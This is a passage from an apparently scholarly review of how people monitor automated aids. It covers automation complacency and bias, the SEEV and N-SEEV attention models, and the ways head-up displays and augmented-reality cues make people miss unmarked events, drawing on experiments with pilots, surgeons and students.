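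Seeing an aid fail early may also explain an apparently contrary result from air traffic control. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, expected students with an aid to rely on it and so overlook more of the events it missed than students without one. The 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and a block of text gave each aircraft's altitude and speed. The main task was to spot two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant constantly comparing numbers. Half the students had an aid that announced all but two of the 24 pairs.

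Students with the aid found 35 of the 40 unannounced pairs (two for each of 20 people), and students without it found 36 of 40. The groups also gave similar ratings of their effort and attentiveness. The researchers had no eye tracker, so they measured scanning indirectly. From time to time three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, and the students also had to respond to these. Both groups spotted the Xs equally fast, and neither slowed down over the two hours.

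This result counts against the idea that every aid draws people away from the evidence. One possible reason for it is that the students had only one display to watch, so no joystick or fuel tank competed for their attention. Thackray and Touchstone suggested another reason. They had told the students with the aid that backing it up was an important part of the job, and students in their laboratory generally took such roles seriously.

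The students also had to keep scanning the blocks of text because the aid never announced the Xs, which appeared in the same blocks as the altitudes. But a row of Xs is visible at a glance, whereas finding two matching altitudes requires comparing them. A student could have scanned every block for Xs and relied on the aid to compare the altitudes, and the measure would not have shown it.

Judging by the detection times, some students may have done this at first. Students with the aid took an average of 28.2 seconds to find the first unannounced pair, which came about fifteen minutes into the session, while students without the aid took 14.1 seconds. Times also varied much more among students with the aid, because a few of these students were very slow. By the second unannounced pair, near the end, the averages were 26.0 seconds with the aid and 23.9 without, and the difference was no longer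 significant.

Every student with the aid had found the first unannounced pair, so the experiment tested long-term reliance only in people who already knew that the aid missed pairs. The two groups also converged partly because the students without the aid got worse. They took longer to find pairs in the second hour than in the first (30.4 seconds against 19.8), and they missed four of the 20 pairs that the aid failed to announce at the end, while students with the aid missed five. Unaided monitoring is therefore a lower standard for comparison than it may seem, at least after an hour or two of comparing altitudes.

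### Wrong advice and missing advice

People may check differently when an aid gives no answer than when it gives a wrong one. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two cases in another simulation of process control. People first worked through several problems with an aid that was always right. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave wrong advice. A control group never had an aid.

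Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of people's diagnoses much more than missing advice did. When the advice was missing, people took longer and were somewhat less accurate. Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and that of missing advice to complacency. They did not report where people looked, and the slower diagnoses could have another cause. People who have accepted an aid's answers on several problems have had less practice at diagnosing problems themselves, so they may be slower even if they look at all the right readings.

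The result matches Skitka's flight simulation, in which students followed the aid's wrong instructions more often than they missed events it didn't announce. Both experiments suggest that people are more likely to check the evidence when the aid gives them nothing to act on.

But missing output helps only if people can tell it is missing. A user who expects a diagnosis and doesn't get one has a reason to open the readings. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the aid displayed nothing both when it missed a fault and when the system was healthy. Among students who had practised with a faultless aid, 80% missed the first fault the aid failed to report, which is close to the 74% of students who followed the wrong diagnosis.

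### Do tired people check less?

If overloaded people cut back on checking first, exhausted people should check less. Manzey's group tested this with 32 engineering students, who used AutoCAMS once during the day and once between four and eight in the morning, after more than twenty hours awake. The researchers thought tired students might rely on the aid to save effort.

The students instead checked more of the evidence at night, opening 97% of the readings needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92% during the day. They also took longer over each decision (22.7 seconds against 19.6). The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis at the end of each student's second session. Seven of the 16 students who saw it during the day followed it, but only one of the 16 who saw it at night did.

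The average rise from 92% to 97% again hides large differences between students, which is why it seems too small to explain the fall from seven errors to one. The seven students who made the error during the day had opened an average of 75.5% of the necessary readings, compared with 94.9% for the nine who avoided it. The seven also checked less thoroughly as the session went on. For the wrong diagnosis itself, they opened 61.5% of the necessary readings, while the nine opened all of them. During the night session, students checked thoroughly throughout.

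The students probably knew that they were at risk of making mistakes and took more care to compensate. They reported more effort at night, and as the session went on they became slower to click on the icon that appeared from time to time as a secondary task. They had evidently decided to let that task suffer rather than the checking. Competition between tasks therefore doesn't always draw attention away from the evidence, because people who think that checking matters can let something else slip instead. A single night in a laboratory can't show whether they would keep this up through months of night shifts with an aid that is almost always right.

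## What do models of visual attention predict when a display is automated?

Engineers designing a new cockpit or control room want to know whether anyone will watch the gauges, but testing every possible layout with pilots takes too much time and money. Psychologists have therefore built models that predict how people will divide their looks, given a description of the display and the job. The best known is SEEV (salience, effort, expectancy and value), which Christopher Wickens and his colleagues began developing in 2001. It extends the older models of Senders and Carbonell.

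### The four terms

A modeller first divides the workplace into areas of interest, such as a gauge, a window or a message panel. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give the probability that a person attends to an area as

P(area) = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V.

The capital letters stand for the area's salience, effort, expectancy and value, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each influences the person. Gore and colleagues built the equation into MIDAS, a NASA computer simulation of people operating complex machines, so they had to find a number for every term.

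Salience is how strongly an event attracts the eye. Gore and colleagues rated events from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for repeated flashing. In MIDAS, a display is salient only during an event such as an alert, which attracts the simulated operator's eye until the operator has looked at the display and detected the alert.

Effort is the work of moving attention to an area, and it is the only term that lowers the score. MIDAS divides the angle between the area and the current fixation by 90 degrees, so a panel 45 degrees away has an effort of 0.5. An area 90 degrees away or more has an effort of 1.

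Expectancy is how often a person expects to see something new in an area. Modellers normally estimate it from the area's bandwidth, which is how often the display changes. However, a display can change without giving the person new information. During a steady descent, the altimeter reading falls at a constant rate, as the pilot expects, so Gore and colleagues count its bandwidth as zero.

Value is how much the information in an area matters. Gore and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the importance of each task by the area's relevance to that task, then adding the results. In their example, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and keeping to the right speed and heading has 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display has a relevance of 0 to the first task and 0.4 to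 the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

Another published version multiplies expectancy by value instead of adding them. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, quotes it as

P(area) = s × S − ef × EF + ev × (EX × V).

If the model adds expectancy and value, it predicts that a busy panel will attract looks even if nothing on it matters. If it multiplies them, a panel with zero value gets no looks from these terms, however busy it is. In either version, the modeller must divide each score by the total to get shares of a person's looks.

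*Integrated Modeling of Cognition and the Information Environment* (Byrne and Kirlik, 2004) tested whether adding a gauge's speed and value predicts attention to it better than multiplying them. Fifteen students watched four gauges for an hour a day over five days. The gauges moved at different speeds, and catching a pointer in its alarm zone earned between one and eight points, depending on the gauge. Adding predicted the time students spent on each gauge better than multiplying did. The students may have sometimes looked at fast-moving gauges that were worth few points. The experiment had few participants and no automation, so it doesn't show which method works better for a display with an automated aid.

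### What an aid changes

An aid adds a new area to the display, and its alerts are salient. Checking the evidence may also take more effort if the designer has moved it to another screen to make room for the aid. A user who expects the aid to announce any fault no longer expects to learn much from the gauges.

The effect of expectancy is easiest to see in a simplified model that leaves out salience and effort and multiplies expectancy by value, which researchers call the EV version. Suppose a user has an evidence panel to watch and a manual task to do, and then gets an aid that they trust. With invented scores, the model gives these shares of looks:

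| Area | Without the aid | With a trusted aid |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence panel | 4 × 3 = 12 (40%) | 1 × 3 = 3 (10%) |
| Aid's panel | none | 3 × 3 = 9 (30%) |
| Manual task | 6 × 3 = 18 (60%) | 6 × 3 = 18 (60%) |

The user looks at the evidence only a quarter as often as before, although its value is still 3. The user thinks the gauges matter just as much, but doesn't expect them to show anything that the aid won't announce.

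The manual task stays at 60% only because the aid's panel takes all the looks that the evidence lost. If the aid's panel had an expectancy of 1, the manual task would get 75% and the two panels 12.5% each. So the model doesn't imply that an aid always frees attention for other work. In Skitka's experiment, the aid did not improve joystick tracking, possibly because its messages took up the freed looks.

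If the modeller adds the same scores with equal weights instead of multiplying them, the evidence panel's predicted share of looks falls from 44% to 21%. That 21% is roughly twice the share that multiplying gives.

Salience would direct more looks to the aid's panel, but mostly just after an alert. It would therefore change the overall shares of looks much more for an aid that updates constantly than for one that rarely displays anything. Effort could matter all the time. On MIDAS's scales, with every weight set to 1, an evidence panel with low expectancy (0.333) and a value of 0.5 scores 0.833, and moving it 45 degrees to the side cuts the score to 0.333. The angle doesn't measure some of the most important kinds of effort. In AutoCAMS, a hidden reading might be close to where the user is looking, but opening it takes a click and making sense of it takes thought. A modeller would have to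 add both separately.

Effort may matter less for experts. *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* (Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which adding effort, with or without salience, did not improve predictions of where experts looked. Some researchers treat the EV version as a standard for optimal attention, both for this reason and because where a good operator looks should depend on what is likely to happen and how much it matters.

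By that standard, the user in the example, who gives the evidence 10% of their looks, is checking it the right amount if 1 is the right expectancy. If the aid misses enough faults to justify an expectancy of 2, the user should give the evidence 18% of their looks and is checking it too little. The EV version is therefore another possible benchmark of the kind Moray and Inagaki called for, but someone still has to decide what the user should expect.

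### When the autopilot is on

Jarvis's study shows how much automation can change where professionals look. Seventeen airline crews flew arrivals into Heathrow in a full-motion Boeing 737 simulator, with and without the autopilot, while both pilots wore eye-tracking glasses. Of the 375 seconds analysed in each arrival, the pilot at the controls spent an average of 212.8 seconds looking at the attitude display when flying by hand. This display shows whether the aircraft's nose is up or down and whether its wings are level. With the autopilot on, the average fell to 47.8 seconds, while time on the navigation display rose from about 18 seconds to 52.5.

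SEEV predicts both changes. The autopilot holds the aircraft steady, so the attitude display provides less new information. The display is also less valuable to the pilot, who no longer needs it to make constant corrections. The figures can't show how much each factor contributed.

The other pilot, whose job was to monitor, also spent less time looking at the attitude display, down from 58.5 seconds to 39.8. British guidance advises pilots to monitor the instruments as they would when flying by hand, which Jarvis thinks may be unrealistic.

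An aid that only diagnoses faults is harder to model, because the gauges keep moving as before. If the modeller estimates expectancy from bandwidth, the evidence panel in the worked example keeps its expectancy of 4 after the aid is added, and its predicted share of looks falls only from 40% to 31%. To predict a fall to 10%, the modeller has to assume that the user trusts the aid to report whatever the gauges show. Most of the predicted drop then comes from an assumption about the user rather than from something a designer could measure on the display.

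### From looking to noticing

Wickens and his colleagues extended SEEV to predict misses as well as looks, since a person who rarely looks at a gauge might still catch a fault by luck. They called the extended model N-SEEV, where the N stands for noticing. SEEV first moves a simulated eye around the display at two fixations a second. Then an event occurs, such as a warning light coming on. The time the eye takes to reach the event depends on where the eye is at that moment, how salient the event is and how much the person expects it. The modeller runs the simulation many times and counts a miss whenever the eye has not landed on the event within 7.5 seconds.

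A simpler calculation shows what this step adds. The eye makes 15 fixations in 7.5 seconds. Suppose that each one has the same chance of landing on the evidence panel, equal to the panel's share of looks. The chance of missing an event there is then

(1 − share)¹⁵.

Without the aid, the evidence panel gets 40% of the user's looks, and the user misses about one event in 2,000. With the trusted aid, the panel gets 10% of looks and the user misses 21% of events. As the panel's share of looks falls, the miss rate rises slowly at first and then quickly. Halving the share from 40% to 20% raises the miss rate to only 3.5%, but halving it from 10% to 5% raises the miss rate from 21% to 46%. The real model also allows for distance and peripheral vision, but the same pattern should hold.

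The calculation also suggests why complacency appears when several tasks compete. If the user in the example no longer has the manual task, the evidence panel gets 3 of 12 points, or 25% of looks, and the miss rate falls from 21% to about 1%. This fits the near-perfect detection that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found when they removed the competing tasks. With so few misses predicted for a single task, a model of this kind cannot easily explain automation bias in people who have only one task and plenty of time.

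### How well do the predictions fit?

SEEV predicts where pilots look fairly well. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2009), in *NT-SEEV*, report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and how pilots divided their attention in a simulated, highly automated Boeing 747 cockpit. The predictions therefore account for about 72% of the variation in where pilots looked.

Predictions of what pilots miss have had a weaker test. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 simulator studies in which pilots met an unexpected event, such as another aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 32% of these events on average. The researchers then compared N-SEEV's predictions with the miss rates in three pairs of conditions: pilots' first surprise and later ones, events outside the window and events on the instrument panel, and flights with and without a display that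 draws the route as a highway in the sky.

The correlation was 0.73, and every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the observed rate. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) report 0.72 in a conference version of the same work, *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*.

Six points are very few for a correlation, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.97. That formula also assumes that the six conditions are independent, but some studies contributed to more than one condition. The model predicted the right direction in all three pairs, but guessing would do that one time in eight.

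The researchers also had the miss rates before they ran the model, which is why the conference version describes the test as "postdictive". They had first tuned the model to an earlier experiment on how people notice changes in cockpit labels, and they took the 7.5-second deadline partly from that experiment. But Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that they also chose the deadline because it gave the best correlation with the pooled miss rates. They set the importance of the main flight display and the outside view to values that reproduced pilots' scanning in earlier studies. These are reasonable ways to build a model, but they make the fit weaker evidence of how the model would perform on a new display.

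The two versions report opposite effects of an event's location. In the conference version, pilots missed 55% of the events outside the window and 19% of those on the instrument panel. In the journal version, which used only events after the first surprise for this comparison, they missed 23% outside and 41% on the panel. The conference version's conclusion agrees with the journal version, so the conference figures may contain an error. However, the correlation barely changed, which is odd.

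N-SEEV did worst on first surprises, which matter most for automated aids. Pilots missed 50% of outside events that were the first surprise of the experiment, and 23% when they had already met one. The model predicted a gap of only about 10 percentage points, rather than 27. Wickens and colleagues suggest that more of the first-surprise studies used the highway display, which makes misses more common. They also suggest that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, because until then the pilot may not realise that anything can go wrong. The model treats a first failure only as less expected than later ones. If the second explanation is right, N-SEEV would underestimate the danger of an aid's first failure.

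Such thin testing is common in this field. *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen*, by Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, reviewed 160 articles on models of pilots. Of the 49 articles on visual attention, 63% included some form of validation, compared with only a quarter of the 12 on how pilots interact with automation. Most of the evidence for SEEV also comes from cockpits, where each instrument has a fixed place and a known purpose. *Evaluation of the SEEV Model of Visual Attention Allocation in ATC Applications* (Schriver and Rantanen, 2007) identifies uncertainty, time pressure and workload as challenges in applying the model to air traffic controllers, and the equation has no separate term for any of them.

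### After the eye lands

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment that did involve an automation failure. At the University of Michigan, people used three camera views to steer a simulated robot arm past obstacles. Some steered by hand, some followed an orange guidance line on the screen, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line for them. They practised for several hours and then completed six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh, wrong coordinates sent the arm towards a table, and a separate hazard warning failed at the same time.

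The researchers used SEEV to predict how long people would take to look at the view that revealed the error, based on how much new information each display offered and how much that information mattered under each kind of control. From the delay, they predicted how often the arm would hit something or enter a forbidden zone. The predictions correlated with what happened at 0.97. In *MIDAS-FAST*, which shares its name with the software tool the project produced, Sebok, Wickens and colleagues give the same figure for the probability of detecting automation failures.

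The correlation is weak evidence because it covers only the three kinds of control. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about one time in six.

People did worse than the model predicted, apparently because some of them looked at the right view but didn't take in what it showed. As Wickens put it, "The eyeball is attending. The mindball is not." SEEV predicts only where people look. MIDAS also models whether an object goes from undetected to detected to comprehended, but this depends on how visible the object is and how long the eye stays on it. MIDAS would therefore count a user who stares at a gauge while thinking about something else as having understood it.

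Grundgeiger and colleagues tested whether people whose looking matches SEEV's predictions are also more aware of what is going on. Sixty-one anesthesiologists wore eye trackers while putting a simulated patient to sleep. The EV version of the model used three experts' ratings of how often each group of objects changed and how much it mattered in each phase. Across five phases and four groups of objects, the predicted shares of looking correlated at 0.78 with the actual shares.

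While the doctors were inserting the breathing tube, the patient's heart rate dropped from 74 beats a minute to 51. Only 13 of the 61 doctors noticed. Doctors whose gaze in this phase was closer to the model's predictions did slightly better on questions about the patient's readings and alarms (correlation 0.255). The share of time they spent looking at the monitoring equipment predicted their scores just as well on its own (0.257). An expert also judged from each doctor's answers whether they understood the patient's overall condition. The gaze of those judged to understand it was not significantly closer to the model's predictions than the gaze of the others.

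The correlation was weak partly because the doctors differed so little. In this phase they spent more than 90% of the time looking at the patient and under 1% looking at the monitors, so nearly all of them matched the model to about the same degree. They could also hear the heart rate and the alarms, which a model of vision leaves out. Most of these doctors divided their gaze roughly as the model predicted but still missed a sudden change in the patient. They had no automated aid, so an aid cannot be the only reason people overlook evidence like this.

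### Where does trust come in?

SEEV has no term for trust, so a modeller has to express it through the other terms. A user who trusts the aid may expect less new information from the gauges, or may feel that the gauges are now the aid's responsibility and so give them less value. In the worked example, cutting the evidence panel's expectancy from 4 to 1 or cutting its value from 3 to 0.75 gives the same score of 3 and 10% of looks, so a researcher couldn't tell the two apart from eye-tracking data. The difference matters to a designer because showing users that the aid fails should raise expectancy, while reminding them of the consequences of a missed fault should raise value.

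Trust can also differ between an aid's functions. In Bahner and colleagues' study, students who had seen the aid miss faults checked more, but only in quiet periods. A model with a single expectancy for each reading can't reproduce this. MIDAS lets a modeller set one expectancy for quiet periods and another for the time after an alarm, but the modeller would need to know in advance how the students' trust differed between the two.

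SEEV takes people's expectations of an aid as given and doesn't model how they learn them by using it. It therefore can't explain why people in the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and his colleagues caught far more failures when the automation's reliability varied than when it was constant. A modeller who calculated expectancy from the average failure rate, which was about the same for both groups, would predict that both groups watched the gauges equally closely.

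*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) explains the drop in monitoring through learning. Its model is a network of simple units whose connections grow stronger or weaker with experience. Monitoring drops as the network gains experience with the automation, so the modeller doesn't have to enter a low expectancy for the gauges. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect and the difference between constant and variable reliability. It also accounts for the effect of task complexity and for how monitoring recovers when the automation occasionally hands control back to the person.

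Researchers already knew these findings when the model appeared, so reproducing them is a weaker test than predicting new ones. But a model that explains them all with a single learning process is more persuasive than one that needs a separate setting for each.

Byrne and Kirlik's experiment gives some direct evidence that people learn how far to rely on a cue. For one group of students, the faster gauges also went into the alarm zone more often, so speed was a reliable guide to where the next alarm would be. Speed was a weaker guide for the other two groups. The groups improved at different rates and divided their looks differently, and the students with the reliable cue scored highest. Byrne and Kirlik concluded that even the best models of attention largely ignored that a display might be only partly reliable, as imperfect aids are.

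## Why do highlights and overlays make people miss what is not marked?

In the SEEV model, the aid and the evidence are in separate places, so a person can't look at both at once. Some aids put them in the same place. A head-up display projects speed, altitude and guidance symbols onto a clear screen in front of the pilot, who sees the runway through them. An augmented-reality headset does something similar for a person on foot, and can attach an arrow or an outline to a real object. With these displays, people don't have to look away from the evidence, and they do many tasks faster and more accurately. But they sometimes miss unmarked things in plain view.

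Psychologists use the term "inattentional blindness" for the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else. The term doesn't explain what role a highlight or overlay plays in that failure.

### How could a mark hide something else?

Suppose a soldier's headset outlines a tank, and the soldier overlooks an unmarked bomb nearby. The outline may have drawn the soldier's eyes when it appeared, an effect called attentional capture, which can happen whether or not the mark is useful. If capture causes such misses, meaningless marks should do about as much harm as accurate ones, and most misses should come just after a mark appears.

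The soldier may instead have looked at the tank deliberately and then kept looking at it too long. This is attentional tunneling, in which a person focuses on one display or marked area for so long that they miss other important events. Tunneling should be worse when the mark is useful or engaging, and it should make people miss events both near the mark and far from it.

A simpler possibility is that the outline covered the bomb or cluttered that part of the scene, making the bomb harder to see. If so, people should mostly miss things under or beside the marks, even when they know what to look for, and moving the marks should solve the problem.

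The soldier may also have stopped searching because, after seeing the outline, they thought the search was done. In that case the search should be shorter, and an eye tracker should show that the soldier never looked at parts of the scene. This can happen only when people choose when to stop searching, so it doesn't easily explain why a pilot who is still landing overlooks something on the runway.

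A simple model shows how much an early stop can matter. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, give the average time of an unaided search as

a + nT/2,

where n is the number of other objects, T is the time it takes to inspect and reject one of them, and a is the time it takes to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by 2 because people find the target, on average, after inspecting half the other objects. A perfect cue cuts the time to a + T.

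In an earlier experiment by the same group, a cue cut the average time to search a room from 10 seconds to 5. The researchers estimated that a search took a fixed 4.6 seconds (a) plus 0.29 seconds for each object inspected (T). By those estimates, people inspected about 19 objects to find the target without the cue and only one with it. An unaided searcher therefore had about an even chance of coming across any other particular object in the room, while a searcher with the cue had almost none. The cue saves time because people skip these inspections, so even a perfect cue can make them miss other things without any capture, tunneling or clutter.

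Eye tracking can't always distinguish these mechanisms, because a symbol on an overlay and the object behind it may be in the same line of sight. Researchers learn more by comparing useful marks with useless ones, or an overlay with the same information on a separate screen.

### Head-up displays and highways in the sky

The classic evidence comes from *Cognitive issues in head-up displays* (Fischer, Haines and Price, 1980). Eight airline pilots landed a simulated Boeing 727 in poor visibility, turbulence and wind shear, sometimes with a head-up display and sometimes with conventional instruments. They kept closer to the correct path with the head-up display, but when an obstacle unexpectedly appeared on the runway, they took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the display and 1.75 seconds without it. Two of the eight never saw the obstacle when using the display.

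Fischer and her colleagues studied only eight pilots and did not test these differences statistically. Wickens and colleagues report that a later meta-analysis (Fadden, Wickens and Ververs, 2000) confirmed that head-up displays impair the detection of very rare events, although they help with most tasks.

Wickens and colleagues pooled simulator studies and found that pilots missed 36% of unexpected events outside the window with a head-up display and 27% without one. For events on the instrument panel, they missed 46% with the display and 51% without it, a difference that was not significant. Pilots using a head-up display are already facing the window, so looking in the wrong direction is unlikely to explain the extra misses outside.

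Clutter could explain why pilots using a head-up display miss things, since the symbols lie over the view. In *Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays*, McCann, Foyle and Johnston set out to test another explanation, that people can attend to the display or to the world beyond it, but not both at once. On this account, a pilot following the guidance symbols has the runway in view but isn't processing it.

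The 36% and 27% miss rates come from partly different sets of studies. Some studies without a head-up display used the highway-in-the-sky display, which shows the route ahead on the instrument panel, but none of the head-up studies did. The highway display makes pilots miss more outside events, so it probably raised the 27%. Head-up displays may therefore increase misses by more than nine percentage points.

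The same confound obscures the effect of surprise. Pilots missed the first unexpected event of an experiment less often with the head-up display than without it (37% against 48%), though this difference was not significant. They missed later events more often with it (40% against 28%). So we can't tell from this analysis whether a head-up display does more harm when an event is completely unexpected.

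The highway display had a larger effect. When the first surprise was outside the window, pilots missed it 55% of the time with the highway and 33% without. These figures, like those for head-up displays, come from the journal version of the analysis. The conference version, *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, pools the studies differently and gives 55% and 26%. The two versions differ on event location, but in both, pilots missed outside surprises much more often with the highway display.

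With the highway display, the direction of gaze probably does matter. A pilot absorbed in the display is looking down at the panel, and the N-SEEV model reproduced the effect by assigning more looks to the panel and fewer to the window. Wickens and colleagues call the effect attentional tunneling. They cite Wickens and Alexander (2009) on simulator studies in which pilots missed more hazards when compelling three-dimensional cockpit displays held their attention. Pilots had good reason to look at the highway, since it showed them where to fly, but they didn't look away from it often enough.

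### Do cues hide more important targets?

In the late 1990s, Yeh, Wickens and colleagues tested whether marking a routine target makes people overlook a more important one. Participants wore a head-mounted display and searched a simulated landscape for military targets. The display cued some of the targets they expected, but never the rarest and most important one, a nuclear weapon. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports that the cues helped people find the expected targets but drew attention away from the weapon. Yeh and colleagues later found that more immersive displays made this worse.

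Warden looked for the same effect in three experiments, which used a desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset and virtual reality. People searched for a routine target, with or without a cue, and for a rarer, high-priority target that was never cued. The cues made the search for routine targets much faster, by about 0.9 to 1.3 standard deviations. In all three experiments, people also made more errors on the high-priority target when the routine target was cued, but the difference was not statistically significant, even when Warden combined the data from about 120 people. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in errors ran from −1 to +10 percentage points, so the cues may have done no harm or substantial harm. The estimate was imprecise because high-priority targets appeared on few trials.

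*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (Nicoll, 2024) is the best attempt to separate the mechanisms. Participants played a video game in which they watched a military scene and clicked on any threats they saw. Some participants had cues that correctly marked the common threats, some had cues that carried no information, and some had no cues. Sometimes a rare threat appeared that no cue marked. The meaningless cues could still capture attention and clutter the scene, but people had little reason to keep attending to them or to treat them as the answer.

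On an ordinary screen, both informative and meaningless cues made people more likely to miss the rare threat, though people's attention followed different patterns with each. When Nicoll repeated the experiment in virtual reality, informative cues did similar harm, but people given meaningless cues performed more like those given none. Nicoll concluded that informative cues cause tunneling, and that meaningless ones add clutter that may or may not matter, depending on the setting. Clutter and capture alone would not explain why informative cues were more consistently harmful.

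Nicoll's experiments also suggest that rarity matters. In the first experiment, the rare threat appeared repeatedly, and informative cues did not significantly reduce its detection. The harm was clearer in the later experiments, where the threat appeared only once. People who have already seen an unmarked threat know to look for another. Warden's participants may also have known to look, since they knew about the high-priority target from the start. But Yeh's participants were also looking for the important target and still missed it more often with cues, so expecting an unmarked target doesn't always protect people from missing it.

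The amount an overlay shows may also matter. Kim, Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *On the Go with AR*, varied the density of virtual objects that people saw in augmented reality while moving, and found that higher density made people less aware of uncommon objects in their real surroundings.

Cues may help and harm through the same process. Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025) tracked the gaze of 20 people as they searched for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*. If a mark works mainly by getting people to look at something they might have skipped, unmarked objects get no such help, and people may look at them less because they are looking at the marked ones.

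### What surgeons miss

Surgeons use augmented displays that outline hidden arteries and nerves over the camera's view of the patient. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) reviews four experiments on what people miss with these displays.

Dixon and colleagues (2013) asked 32 surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope, a small camera for seeing inside the body, to a target in a model cadaver. The researchers had left a screw inside and draped the optic nerve into the sinus, a critical complication. The 15 participants with an augmented view steered more accurately, but only one noticed the screw and none noticed the nerve. Of the 17 with a standard view, seven noticed the screw and seven noticed the nerve.

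These numbers depend on how the researchers questioned the surgeons. They asked each surgeon four increasingly specific questions, from whether anything seemed unusual to whether there was a screw, and only four of the 32 reported anything unusual. Hults and colleagues add that a surgeon who spotted one oddity may have started looking for others, so only the first oddity is clearly a test of inattentional blindness. Neither problem easily explains why the group with the augmented view did so much worse.

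In a 2014 follow-up, Dixon's group gave everyone the same guidance, either over the camera's view or on a second monitor. Eight of 25 people noticed the screw with the overlay, compared with 15 of 25 who used the second monitor. Almost nobody in either group noticed the nerve. The result for the screw suggests that the overlay itself did some harm, either by cluttering the view or by holding attention, but a gap this size between such small groups is only borderline evidence.

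An experiment by Marcus and colleagues (2015) suggests that guidance can make people miss things even when it doesn't clutter their view. Medical students and junior doctors looked for an aneurysm in a model head, where the researchers had left a surgical clip. Nine of the ten people without guidance noticed the clip. Only four of ten noticed it when the guidance was on a separate screen, where it could not cover anything, and two to four of ten noticed it with overlays, depending on the type. Every kind of guidance also made people faster. They may have missed the clip because the guidance held their attention, or because they spent less time looking around.

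Hughes-Hallett and colleagues (2015) found that an overlay made no difference to what 73 surgeons and surgical residents noticed in a video of an operation. With or without it, about a quarter noticed a stray swab at the edge of the scene and about 90% noticed a suture in the centre. If clutter were the main problem, the overlay should have reduced these numbers. But the viewers weren't steering anything, so they had no need to follow it. A demanding task did make a difference, as only three of the 39 people who had to count instrument movements noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who just watched. Together, the four experiments suggest that people miss more when they are busy using the guidance than when it is merely on the screen.

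An overlay can also distract people from other information about the same task. In *Visual Cue Interactions in AR-Guided Needle Insertion* (2026), novices guided a needle into a biopsy practice model. In some trials, a coloured map on the surface turned greener as they neared the right position. The novices rated the task as easier with the colours but finished farther from the centre of the target. The researchers suggest that the colours drew attention to the needle's position near the surface and away from subtler signs of error.

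Some of the novices said the green reassured them that the needle was aligned, so they may have stopped correcting its aim too early. The researchers doubt that the novices were trading accuracy for speed, because the colours did not reliably shorten the task. The timing is also some evidence against the novices having stopped early, but a person could stop correcting the aim and still take just as long to finish inserting the needle.

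### How accurate does a mark have to be?

A display that marks the wrong object is worse than one that only leaves the real target unmarked, because it also gives the user a reason to look elsewhere. *Cooking Up a Better AR Experience* (Raikwar, 2024) tested this using the mistakes of a real machine-learning system rather than mistakes chosen by experimenters. In each search, participants saw a picture of an object made from toy bricks and then looked for it among 40 such objects around a room. All 53 participants did 40 searches without help and 40 with an arrow in their headset. The arrow was always right for 28 of them, while for the other 25 an image-recognition system controlled it and was right 88.9% of the time.

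| | Right object chosen | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No arrow (perfect-arrow group) | 88.5% | 9.2 s |
| Perfect arrow | 98.8% | 3.7 s |
| No arrow (machine-learning group) | 89.6% | 9.7 s |
| Machine-learning arrow | 90.7% | 8.3 s |

An error rate of 11% wiped out almost all the gain in accuracy and most of the gain in speed. When the arrow was wrong, people chose the right object only 33% of the time, although Raikwar had warned everyone that the system could fail. They took 16.3 seconds, compared with 7.3 when it was right. The delay suggests that many people suspected a mistake and searched again, but still didn't find the right object.

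Raikwar's figures make it possible to estimate when such an arrow stops improving accuracy. For people to average 90.7% overall and 33% on the wrong arrows, they must have been right about 98% of the time when the arrow was correct. (Raikwar gives 88.3%, which doesn't fit the average and may be a misprint.) If r is the share of arrows that are correct, the arrow improves accuracy when

0.98r + 0.33(1 − r) > 0.896,

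or when r is above about 87%. An arrow that is wrong more than about 13% of the time would therefore leave people less accurate than no arrow at all. This threshold applies only if they keep trusting it to the same degree, and most people trust an aid less as they see it make more mistakes.

The kind of mark also matters. Warden and colleagues (2023) had 56 people search for a target among 48 objects in a room, using an arrow that pointed at it, a small map of its location, or a picture of it. For one group, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials. The arrow and the map helped more than the picture, but the most effective cue was also the one people followed most often when it was wrong. An arrow leaves the user to inspect one object and compare it with a fading memory of the target, while a picture makes the user search for a match and gives them something to check the object against.

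Warden and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier study of soldiers by Yeh and colleagues (2003), which compared an arrow in a headset with a hand-held display. Cues on both were right 85% of the time. The headset helped more when the cue was right but did more harm when the cue pointed to something that wasn't a target.

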